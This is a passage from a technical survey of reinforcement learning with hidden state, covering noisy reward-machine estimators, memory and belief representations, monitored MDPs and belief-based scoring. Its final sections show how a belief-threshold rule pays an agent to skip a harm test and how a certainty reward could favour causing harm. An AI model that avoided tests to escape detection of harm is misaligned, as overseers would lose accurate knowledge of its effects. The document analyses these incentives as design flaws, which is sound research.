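In the gold-mining example, the robot assigns one cell a 0.3 chance of yielding gold. After one dig there, IBU gives a 0.3 probability that the robot has gold. After a second dig, IBU applies the same 0.3 to the remaining 0.7, for a total of 0.51. After *k* digs, the belief is 1 − 0.7^*k*.

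| Digs in the same cell | IBU's belief that the robot has gold | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.3 |

After the first dig, the correct probability that the robot has gold stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. Adding the cell's contents to the hidden state gives this result. Before the first dig, the pair (gold in cell, none collected) has probability 0.3 and the pair (no gold in cell, none collected) has probability 0.7. The first dig changes the first pair to (gold in cell, gold collected) and leaves the second unchanged, and further digs change neither. IBU discards the correlation between the cell's contents and the robot's load after every step, the same error an agent makes when it keeps separate beliefs about correlated variables.

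A formula of this form is correct when attempts are independent. The parcel robot's gripper fails independently on each attempt, so a second attempt raises the robot's belief from 0.8 to 0.96. The expression 1 − 0.7^*k* would also be correct for one dig in each of *k* different cells with independent contents. But the detector outputs 0.3 for each dig whether or not the digs are independent, so the agent cannot tell from that output alone whether another dig gives it a fresh chance.

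The error affects where the robot digs. Suppose it has time for two digs and can reach two cells, one with a 0.6 chance of gold and the other with a 0.3 chance. If the cells are independent, digging once in each finds gold with probability 1 − 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.72. Digging twice in the better cell finds gold with probability 0.6, but IBU calculates this as 0.84 and so favours the worse plan. An agent using Naive digs once in the 0.6 cell and treats the gold as certain. In Li and colleagues' example, that cell contains iron pyrite.

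For this small grid, updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell repairs IBU, and the repaired version serves as the TDM estimator. The repair does not work for camera images, because the agent rarely receives exactly the same input twice and has no list of the inputs that share an error. A trained network has to learn from data which inputs do.

### What the trained agents did

Li and colleagues tested the estimators in four domains, with eight runs of each method. Besides gold mining, these were:

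- **Traffic Light.** A vehicle must drive through an intersection, collect a package and return home. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light while reversing. The penalty for running a red light comes only when it gets home.
- **Kitchen.** A robot in the foyer of a house must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, and the robot cannot tell which until it enters the kitchen.
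- **Colour Matching.** A simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, and then enter a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

The gold-mining detector used fixed probabilities. In the other three domains, Li and colleagues trained neural networks as detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, with the true labels and machine states. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors while the policy learned, to check that the difficulty came from partial observability and not a shortage of data.

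They compared these agents with an oracle that saw the true labels and with an agent that had memory but did not use the reward machine. In the three larger domains, the memory-only agent used Recurrent PPO, a standard algorithm for POMDPs, and made little progress in any of them. Agents using TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and performed about as well at the end, even though they could not see the true labels. Results for the other two estimators varied by domain.

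| Domain | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

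In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time, so Naive always predicts that a vehicle reversing through the intersection has not broken the rule. The agent received the true penalty in training, but only after it got home, and its progress estimate was the same whether or not it had run a red light. IBU's estimate includes the probability of a violation, which was enough for the agent to learn to wait.

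In Kitchen, IBU treats every step in the foyer as another 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After *t* steps its belief is 1 − (2/3)^*t*, which reaches 0.98 after ten steps, while the correct probability is still 1/3. Agents using IBU wandered outside the kitchen until they estimated that the work was finished. Naive predicts that no chore is done, because 1/3 is below one half. This is often wrong, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what remains. If each chore had been done with probability 2/3, Naive would have predicted that every chore was done.

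These failures were all avoidable. Each policy also received a record of the history, so by the second theorem it could have ignored a misleading estimate, but the agents did not learn to do so.

A policy can also succeed with a poor estimator. In Colour Matching, the detectors were least certain when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and the trained agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. On 100 fixed runs of random behaviour, which did not avoid uncertain cases, TDM predicted the true machine state better than Naive or IBU, as it did in the other three domains.

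TDM's training data must be labelled with the states of a particular reward machine, so a new task requires a new predictor. If an event is very rare, the data may contain too few examples of what follows it. Naive and IBU use detectors for individual events, which a designer can reuse in any task with the same events. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, as the event detector in Traffic Light, without training it on the task. Naive and IBU were nearly as accurate with GPT-4o as with the detector trained on true labels.

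### Sensors with known error rates

Li and colleagues' agents depend on true rewards during training, which a designer may not be able to supply. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which calculates rewards from its belief about the reward machine's state. It still requires noise-free signals of when a run ends and whether the run succeeded. Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine by searching for a simple automaton that explains most of the noisy records.

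Each event has its own yes-or-no sensor with known error rates. Prob-IRM combines the reading with how common the event is. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the extended version from October 2026, gives an example in which 2 of the 108 cells in an office contain a coffee machine and the sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is one. By Bayes' rule, a detection means coffee with probability

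(0.99 · 2) / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) = 0.65.

Prob-IRM then applies IBU to these probabilities, so it has the same error. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor fires twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The 2026 paper describes this as an overestimate, because repeated readings of one cell reflect the same fact, but reports little effect in its experiments.

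The correct figure depends on how the sensor fails. If it always gives the same reading in the same cell, the belief should stay at 0.65. If errors are independent across readings, Bayes' rule gives 0.995. IBU's 0.88 is wrong in both cases. IBU also ignores contrary evidence. With independent errors, a detection followed by a non-detection in the same cell should cancel out and return the belief to 2/108, or about 0.02, but IBU leaves it at 0.65.

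In the 2026 version, success earns 1 and failure −1, so the expected reward of a step is the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. If the belief in success rises by 0.6 and the belief in failure by 0.1, the agent receives 0.5. Such rewards may be rare early in training, so Prob-IRM adds reward shaping, which pays for partial progress. Each machine state *u* has a potential Φ(*u*), equal to the number of machine states minus the fewest moves from *u* to success. The extra reward is

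γ · Σ *b′*(*u*) · Φ(*u*) − Σ *b*(*u*) · Φ(*u*).

For example, a task might have two events in a fixed order and four machine states, one of which is failure. The potentials are 2 at the start, 3 after the first event and 4 on success. If the agent was certain it was at the start and now gives probability 0.65 to the first event having occurred and 0.35 to still being at the start, its average potential is 2.65. At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 · 2.65 − 2, or about 0.62. In an ordinary MDP, rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal, because each step's reward subtracts the potential that the previous step's reward added.

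In the 2024 experiments, shaping substantially reduced the number of training episodes needed, and the reduction was larger with noisier sensors. In the 2026 experiments, which used a different learning algorithm and more data before each update of the automaton, shaping still sped up learning but had a small effect on final performance.

The 2026 paper tests Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three tasks with moving coloured balls, at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event is noisy (or the sensors for two events, where either can come first). Prob-IRM performed about as well as an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine, except on the longest office task at 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered its average. Recurrent PPO solved none of the office tasks reliably, even with perfect sensors. An earlier method that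 treated sensor readings as correct usually did well without noise and much worse with it.

Longer tasks are harder because every stage adds another chance of error. At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to get worse at four and did very badly at five. According to the 2026 paper, error-free records of success become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer, which makes the automaton harder to learn.

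When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. At every step, noise shifts a little belief towards "task complete", and the system ends the run once the belief in success or failure reaches one half. If each uneventful step shifted 1% of the remaining belief, the run would end after 69 steps. The automaton that Prob-IRM learned described the task less accurately, but false belief built up more slowly in it.

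### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so a designer can use one to detect events instead of building a sensor. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to label images by asking questions such as "Is the drawer open?" Querying it at every step of a live run would take too much computation, so they train a small network to imitate its answers.

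Their belief update takes account of how often the detector is wrong. Let *d* be the set of events that the detector reports. The new belief is

*b′*(*u′*) ∝ Σ *b*(*u*) · P(σ | *u*) · P(*d* | σ),

where the sum runs over the same pairs (*u*, σ) as in IBU and the results are scaled to add up to 1. P(*d* | σ) comes from the detector's measured rates of true and false detections. P(σ | *u*) is the probability of the events σ when the machine is in state *u*, and it can rule out impossible combinations. Because it differs between machine states, later reports can lower the probability of a stage that the agent seemed to have reached.

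In one example, an agent on a grid must reach a red object. Every object has a colour and a shape. The detector finds 90% of the properties that are present and reports 5% of those that are absent. If it reports "red" but no shape, Naive marks the task as complete. The update gives a probability of 0.94 that the agent is still at the start, because a false "red" on an empty cell is much more likely than a missed shape on a red object. If the detector reports "red" and "circle", the probability of success is 0.84.

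Parac, Ardon and colleagues also write physical constraints into the reward machine. A drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so they add a machine state for "unlocked". A false report of an open drawer then cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. The hidden state now includes a lasting fact about the environment, just as the joint belief includes the contents of the gold cell.

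They tested the method on 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot workspace and a 3D room, with five runs each. The agents learned from recorded data and from rewards that the system calculated from its belief. Success rates ranged from 0.53 to 1.00. On each task, the best of three methods without a reward machine scored between 0.00 and 0.73. Two of these methods asked the vision-language model to judge the whole task at once, and the third imitated the recorded behaviour. Experts wrote the reward machines, the events and the values of P(σ | *u*) for these tests. In a separate test, Gemma proposed the events and wrote the machines, and 114 of its 120 machines were equivalent to the experts' versions.

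In the grid world and the 3D room, the labels were accurate enough for Naive and IBU to do about as well as the full update. The robot workspace was harder to label, and the choice of estimator mattered on three of its four tasks.

| Task in the robot workspace | Naive | IBU | Full update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
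| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Naive and IBU ran here on reward machines without the additional states, so the differences measure the new update and the physical constraints together.

Gemma was at least 97% accurate at recognising unlocked handles and a cube inside the drawer, but only 75% accurate for an open drawer and 59% for a fully open window. The smaller network reported an open window in 38% of the frames where the window was fully open, and its published precision implies that it did the same in about 30% of the other frames. One such report therefore multiplies the odds that the window is fully open by only about 1.25. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute the low score on the closing task to these labels. But a different learning algorithm given the same detector-based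 rewards reached 0.92 on that task, so the labels were not the only cause.

They also added artificial errors to the true labels in the grid world, flipping each label independently with a fixed probability. On a task that requires visiting six objects in a partly fixed order, flipping 2% of the labels gave success rates of 0.55 for Naive, 0.00 for IBU and 0.79 for the full update. At 5%, the rates were 0.16, 0.00 and 0.52. Correlated errors cannot explain IBU's failure, because these errors were independent. The version of IBU in this test assumed that every combination of events was equally likely beforehand, so at a 2% error rate, a frame without a detection still left a 2% chance that the event had occurred. Over 47 frames, the average length of a recorded run, this adds up to a belief of 0.61 in an event that the detector never reported.

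The full update needs the detector's error rates, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues measure on a small set of runs with true labels. Rough values may be enough when the detector is good. With 2% of the labels flipped, assuming half or twice the true rate changed the success rate by at most 0.02. With 5% flipped, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate spread the belief so widely that the agent learned nothing and its success rate fell to 0. The update also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the true events. Successive frames look alike, so a model that misjudges a window in one frame may well misjudge it in the next, and the agent would then count one mistake several times.

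## Learning from histories when the reward is not observed

To update a belief, an agent needs a model of how the environment changes, what observations each state produces and how the objective variable changes. An agent without a model can learn a policy that depends directly on its history. Histories grow with every step, so designers usually compress them into a memory of fixed size. A window keeps only the most recent actions and observations. A finite controller has a fixed set of memory states and a rule that determines the next memory state based on the current one, the latest action and the latest observation. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers and updates it from the same inputs, using a rule learned in training.

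### When a short window is enough

A window of recent history works when older information stops mattering. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs, then take the same actions and receive the same observations. If their beliefs always converge, a property called filter stability, neither agent needs to remember how it started. According to *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020), filter stability is the main influence on how much performance an agent loses by using a window.

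Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, treat each window as a state of an ordinary MDP. Their algorithm takes random actions for one long run, counts the transitions between windows, and plans with the resulting estimates. They measure the gap between two beliefs as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. They call a filter stable if every shared step multiplies this gap by at most 1 − ρ, for some ρ above 0.

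Their guarantee assumes that any hidden state can follow any other with probability at least α, and that every observation has probability at least β in every state. With *S* hidden states, they set ρ = *S*αβ. For rewards between −1 and 1, the loss from using a window of *m* observations instead of the full history is then at most

4(1 − ρ)^(*m* − 1) / (1 − γ)².

Under these assumptions, a surprising observation can still widen the gap between two beliefs. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's test problem, one of two hidden states holds at any time, the state switches with probability 0.05 per step, and a probe identifies it correctly 97.5% of the time. If two agents give the first state probabilities of 0.975 and 0.934, and a probe at the next step points to the second state, their probabilities become 0.247 and 0.173, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.07. After *n* shared steps the gap is at most (1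 − α)^*n*, so it still vanishes over many steps, which is enough for long windows to work.

The bound is uninformative for short windows. In the test problem ρ is 0.0025, so at γ = 0.9 the bound falls below 1 only once the window reaches about 2,400 observations. Jordan and Kamgarpour tested windows of one to five and found that the best achievable value rose with length. With a short window, the best policy was to probe once, act on the result until it was about to leave the window, and probe again. But longer windows need more data. Each extra observation multiplies the run length in the guarantee by roughly (*A*/β)², or 14,400 in this problem, where *A* is the number of actions.

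### Why totals and completed steps break windows

A total that never falls violates the main assumption. An agent that has done 3 units of harm can never return to 2, so α is 0 in the enlarged model and the guarantee disappears. A counterexample takes two lines:

1. A light shows red or green with equal probability, where red means that one unit of harm has occurred, and then *m* steps pass in which the agent sees nothing.
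2. The agent earns 1 for ordering a repair after red or for carrying on after green, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that remembers the light earns 1, while an agent with a window of *m* observations earns 0.5 on average because the light is no longer in its window. A longer window fails in the same way after a longer delay. The gap between the belief after red and the belief after green stays at 1 throughout. The same thing happens when the light indicates that the agent has finished the first stage of a task.

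A controller with two memory states solves this problem by entering one state on red and the other on green, and staying there. With more states, it can count visible harm up to a limit. If the harm is hidden, the controller has to store probabilities instead, which a finite number of memory states can usually only approximate. A window of recent observations can still be enough if a gauge displays the total harm, or if the total resets every day and the window covers a full day.

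### What recurrent networks remember

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested a version of this problem called the T-Maze. The agent learns from its first observation whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, then walks 50 or 100 cells and has to turn toward the treasure. The researchers trained several types of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action and measured, in bits, how much information each network's memory contained about the correct belief.

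In the 50-cell maze, the belief carries at most 6.67 bits. Networks that found the best policy scored up to about 6.5 bits, and no network that scored below 5 achieved the maximum return. Only one bit of the belief encodes the side of the treasure, and the rest describe the agent's position, so the information score alone does not show that a network remembered the side. Whether it did can be judged from the return, because an agent that has forgotten the side finds the treasure only half the time.

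Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, with noisy observations of each. During training, the memory gained information about the variables that mattered and lost information about the others. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. If the training reward does not depend on accumulated harm, training does not reward a network for keeping a record of it, and may remove whatever record the network had. In the experiment, the loss was only partial. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

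Researchers often test for a belief by fitting a simple function, called a probe, that predicts it from a network's internal activity. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), probes of a simulated aircraft's recurrent network recovered the aircraft's position, its distance from the nearest intruder, and information that was no longer in its current observation. An agent without memory could not learn the task.

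A successful probe is weak evidence that training produced the belief. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, could recover the correct belief even from some untrained networks. An untrained recurrent network still carries a jumbled record of its history, and a flexible enough probe can compute the belief from that record. So they also fitted a function in the other direction, from the belief to the network's activity. This function can be accurate only if the activity leaves out details of the history that do not affect the belief.

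One study compared agents trained on reward alone with agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward. Both kinds came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the memory trained on prediction matched the correct belief more closely. On two tasks the difference also affected behaviour. One was a hard version of the tiger problem in which the tiger moves. The other had eleven levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5, the other nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave a small reward that encoded which lever gave 5. Agents trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but only the agents trained on prediction consistently used the information it gave.

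Training a network to predict helps it track only variables that affect what the agent sees. If harm changes neither the observations nor any visible reward, the network can predict perfectly without tracking it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines a case similar to hidden task progress. An agent steers an automaton towards an accepting state and sees every symbol the automaton reads, so it could compute the automaton's state from its history. The study measures task success separately from whether the network represents that state, because an agent can also succeed through a shortcut. Training on prediction recovered the state only as the observations became more informative about it.

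### Beliefs inside transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read a whole sequence at once instead of updating a memory step by step. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict sequences produced by two hidden processes that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered the correct belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implies, so the network was using that belief to make them. This kind of editing worked less well for some other processes.

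The network kept a separate belief for each process. This was correct because the two processes started out independent and the sequence showed every signal that passed between them. Ehrlich and colleagues found that merging some of these signals, which removed detail from the sequence, could destroy this separation and force the network to use a larger representation. Keeping separate beliefs would also be a mistake for a hidden machine and the harm it causes.

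Results are weaker for larger language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), probes recovered beliefs from the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, but the model's predictions reflected those beliefs imperfectly. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a changing variable in ordinary prose and found that the model's belief about it was a noisier version of the ideal belief.

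All these transformers learned to predict text or symbols, not to earn rewards. Their way of weighting the past may also suit some hidden variables better than others. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studied a small transformer in which earlier symbols influenced the belief less the further back they were. That is appropriate when the hidden state keeps changing, but it may be less suitable for tracking total harm, because a unit of harm counts as much after a thousand steps as after one.

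### Rewards that a monitor hides

A network can learn to keep the right information only if its training signal depends on that information. In a monitored MDP, the signal may be missing. The agent sees the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each. The environment produces a reward *r*ᴱ and the monitor produces a reward *r*ᴹ, which is often a penalty for being observed. The agent always sees *r*ᴹ, but it sees either the true value of *r*ᴱ or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". Its aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of *r*ᴱ + *r*ᴹ, whether or not it sees *r*ᴱ.

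The environment reward depends only on a state and action that the agent can see. Once the agent has learned this relationship, it can work out rewards that the monitor hides. If the reward also depended on a hidden total, the agent would have to estimate that total from the history and would again need a suitable memory.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use a corridor with a button that turns on monitoring. Suppose a coin worth 0.1 lies one step to the agent's left and a coin worth 1 lies four steps to its right. The button is in the starting cell, monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, γ is 0.99, and the run ends when the agent takes a coin.

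| Plan | Return | Does the agent see the coin's reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin, monitor off | 0.10 | No |
| Take the right coin, monitor off | 0.97 | No |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | 0.18 | Yes |

The second plan is best, but an agent that uses optimism, a common exploration method, never finds it. The agent assumes that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise, so it gives both coins the same high value and takes the nearer one. Because it never observes the reward, it never corrects its estimate, and it takes the same coin in every run.

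Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the estimated rewards. Their agent finds the state and action it has tried least. If it has tried that pair too few times for the length of training so far, it goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise, it follows its current best policy. It learns how to reach each pair by rewarding itself for arriving, which it can always observe. They proved that this method converges to the best policy if the agent can reach every state and has some way to observe every reward.

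They compared the new method with five other exploration methods in small grid worlds, over 100 runs with each of five monitors. One monitor randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. The others required the agent to ask, press a button, find the right expert or complete a sequence of actions, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism was ideal when the environment was predictable and every reward was visible, but randomly hiding rewards was enough to make it fail.

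### Results that the agent can never observe

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues give an example in which the agent has three actions. Going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a treasure chest or a snake, and the agent can never observe which. The table uses the rewards from one of their larger tests.

| Action | Reward if a chest is on the left | Reward if a snake is on the left | Worst case |
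|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The agent cannot learn from practice which column is correct. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward the agent can never observe has its lowest possible value. Here that policy is to go up, which guarantees 0.1 but gives up 0.9 if there is a chest on the left.

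Unlike an optimistic agent, a pessimistic one may avoid an action whose reward it could have observed with more effort. The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm therefore spends some episodes looking for rewards it has not yet seen. In the others, it follows the policy that would be best if unseen rewards were as bad as possible. With high probability, its policy is nearly minimax-optimal at all but a bounded number of steps. This bound is inversely proportional to *q*, the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward, so lowering *q* from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 20.

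Monitored MBIE-EB outperformed Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 test problems and roughly matched it on the other five. In a further test, the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time when it was on, and never in some cells. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells, while the older method kept visiting them. It needed about 30% fewer steps when the designer gave it a model of the monitor in advance.

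The hidden cells in that test had the lowest possible reward, −10, so the pessimistic assumption was correct. The test shows that the algorithm can act on this assumption, but it doesn't measure how much reward the algorithm loses when the unseen outcome is harmless. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would eventually have avoided the cells too if its initial reward estimates had been pessimistic instead of random. If every reward is unobservable, pessimism gives no guidance because every action has the same worst case.

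### Guessing unseen rewards from similar ones

An agent can also estimate a hidden reward from rewards it has seen in similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a simulated robot that waters plants. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

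In one experiment, the robot could observe its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. With the learned reward model, it soon stopped observing its reward and watered the plants well. When the designers counted missing rewards as 0 instead, the robot observed its reward at every step. Unobserved spills and overwatering seemed to carry no penalty, but unobserved successful watering also seemed to earn nothing. When the designers discarded all steps with missing rewards, the robot learned to observe its reward only when it watered a plant.

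In another experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of a room. It watered plants about equally well in both halves, although no experience could prove that watering was right in the unmonitored half. The researchers then added cacti to that half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot had no evidence that the difference mattered and watered them at a similar rate.

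To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and optimised the policy for the worst of ten models drawn at random. This penalises unfamiliar actions, because the models' predictions agree where they have data and can differ elsewhere. In a room that also contained new kinds of plant, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model watered one new kind an average of 4.01 times per episode (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). The cautious policy watered it about 80% less often, and watered familiar plants in the unmonitored half 16% more often. The method relies on differences between the models, so it would not have corrected a mistake about cacti that every model shared.

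### Training with information that is later removed

A designer may be able to measure the objective variable during training even if the agent cannot observe it after deployment. Researchers call such measurements privileged information. For example, a simulator can record exactly how much harm has occurred, and a laboratory can have sensors that the finished robot will not carry.

Privileged information can supply the true reward. If the policy receives only the ordinary history, training on true rewards teaches it which actions are best on average after each history. Privileged information can also supply correct answers for training a network that estimates the hidden variable, as in the task-progress predictors that Li and colleagues trained on true reward-machine states. Lambrechts and colleagues propose, but do not test, an additional training objective that directly rewards a network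 for keeping information about the true belief in its memory. This could help the network remember variables that it would not learn to remember from reward or prediction alone.

These methods do not give the agent the value of the hidden variable in a particular run. The parcel robot's gripper fails unnoticed one time in five, and no form of training can raise the robot's expected return above 0.630.

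Misusing privileged information can make the robot worse. Suppose a designer trains it to copy an expert that can see whether it holds the parcel. The expert leaves as soon as it has the parcel, so after each attempt it leaves 80% of the time and tries again 20% of the time. The robot cannot tell these cases apart, so it learns to leave or retry at random in the same proportions. It often leaves after a single attempt, and its expected return is only 0.590. Training on the true reward would favour trying exactly twice, which the expert has no reason to demonstrate.

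The policy must also be trained without the inputs it will lack in deployment. For example, the recurrent agents of Kuo and colleagues receive each reward as an input to their memory, so they could come to depend on rewards that would be unavailable in deployment.

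## Scoring the agent's belief in place of the hidden fact

Training on true rewards requires someone to measure the hidden variable, at least for a while. If nobody can, a designer may score the agent's belief about the variable instead, for example by penalising the agent in proportion to the probability that it has caused harm. On average, this can give exactly the same result as scoring the harm itself, but a different formula can reward the agent for staying ignorant.

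### Why information cannot shift the expected belief

Suppose an agent either has or has not caused harm, and nothing it does now can change that. It gives harm a probability *p*. After an observation *o*, Bayes' rule changes this to *p* · Pr(*o* | harm) / Pr(*o*). Before the observation arrives, the agent's expected new belief is

Σ Pr(*o*) · *p* · Pr(*o* | harm) / Pr(*o*) = *p* · Σ Pr(*o* | harm) = *p*,

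because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1. The same holds for any series of tests, even if the agent chooses each test in light of earlier results. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on an online forum about reasoning, puts it in terms of evidence: a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must come with a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

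If the penalty is 10 times the agent's belief in harm, the expected penalty is therefore 10*p*, whatever the agent chooses to find out. More generally, if *r*(*m*) is the score for a value *m* of the hidden variable and the agent's beliefs are correct, the belief-based score Σ *b*(*m*) · *r*(*m*) has the same expected value as *r*(*m*) under every policy. Information alone doesn't improve the agent's expected score, but it may help the agent cause less harm in future, which does.

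This agreement depends on correct beliefs. An agent that tracks its progress with IBU becomes more confident that it has gold each time it digs in the same cell, so a linear score would reward it for pointless digging. The designer and the agent may also start from different priors. *Information Validates the Prior* shows that, under certain conditions, when two people have different priors, each expects better information to bring the other's average belief closer to their own. Suppose the agent gives harm a probability of 0.08 and the designer gives it 0.2. If the agent takes a test that is right 90% of the time, the agent expects its belief to stay at 0.08 on average, but the designer expects the agent's belief to rise to 0.12 on average.

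### A limit that pays for skipping a test

Now suppose the designer lets the agent continue only while the probability it assigns to having caused harm is at most 0.10. That probability is currently 0.08, and the agent can take the same 90% accurate test.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Belief in harm afterwards | May the agent continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.08 · 0.9 + 0.92 · 0.1 = 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.164 = 0.44 | No |
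| No alarm | 0.836 | 0.008 / 0.836 = 0.01 | Yes |

The average belief after the test is still 0.08. But if the agent earns 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping, it earns 1 by skipping the test and only 0.836 on average by taking it. It therefore skips the test, although the harm is the same either way. Among 1,000 such agents, 80 have caused harm, and all 80 continue if they skip the test. Taking the test would stop 72 of them, along with 92 harmless agents.

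The rule has this effect because it is a step function of the belief, equal to 1 for beliefs up to 0.10 and 0 for higher beliefs. The rule has the opposite effect just above this limit. An agent with a belief of 0.12 must stop if it learns nothing more, but a test would give it a 0.804 chance of a clear result, which would allow it to continue.

Decision theorists noticed this problem in the 1970s. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which information had negative value, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. In the example above, by contrast, a perfect test would lower the agent's score by only 0.08, compared with 0.164 for the 90% accurate test, because it raises no false alarms. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, illustrated Blau's anomalies with another numerical example.

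Information has negative value here because the rule does not let the agent ignore it. A chance constraint that applies only once, at the start, removes the reason to skip the test but also lets the agent continue after an alarm.

A penalty on the harm itself works better. Suppose continuing is worth 1 if the agent has caused no harm and −9 if it has. The expected value of continuing is 1 − 10*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.10, so an agent with no further information stops at the same limit as before. At *p* = 0.08, continuing without the test is worth 0.2. Taking the test and stopping after an alarm is worth 0.836 − 10 · 0.008, or 0.756, so the agent takes the test. The planner can calculate the expected penalty from the belief, so nobody has to observe the harm.

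### Rewards for knowing

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to find something out. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) introduced the ρ-POMDP for this purpose. The expected reward for an action in an ordinary POMDP is always linear in the belief, but in a ρ-POMDP the designer can use any function ρ(*b*, *a*) of the belief and the action as the reward. The states, observations and belief updates stay the same.

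One example from Araya-López and colleagues is a search for a hidden object. An agent can know where the object is without having seen it, if it has already searched everywhere else. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot account for this, and adding the whole history to the state would make the model enormous. In some tasks, the designer can instead reward what the agent does with the information. A medical diagnosis, for instance, fits an ordinary POMDP that rewards a correct final guess. But even if information is only ever a means to an end, Araya-López and colleagues argue, designers sometimes separate gathering it from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will find or how to respond.

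A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *b*(*s*) log₂ *b*(*s*). It is 0 bits if the agent is certain and log₂ *N* bits if it considers *N* states equally likely. A designer can reward certainty by setting the reward to log₂ *N* minus the entropy. This reward is convex, meaning its average over several beliefs is never less than its value at the average belief. Since a test leaves the average belief unchanged, it can never lower the expected value of a convex reward. In the harm example, the reward is 0.60 before the test. It falls to 0.01 after an alarm, which leaves the agent very unsure, and rises to 0.92 after a clear result. The expected reward after the test is 0.77, so the agent now takes the test.

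But this reward is just as high if the agent is certain that it has caused harm. An agent rewarded only for certainty could therefore get the maximum reward by deliberately causing harm. The framework allows the designer to remove this incentive by adding a large enough ordinary expected penalty for harm.

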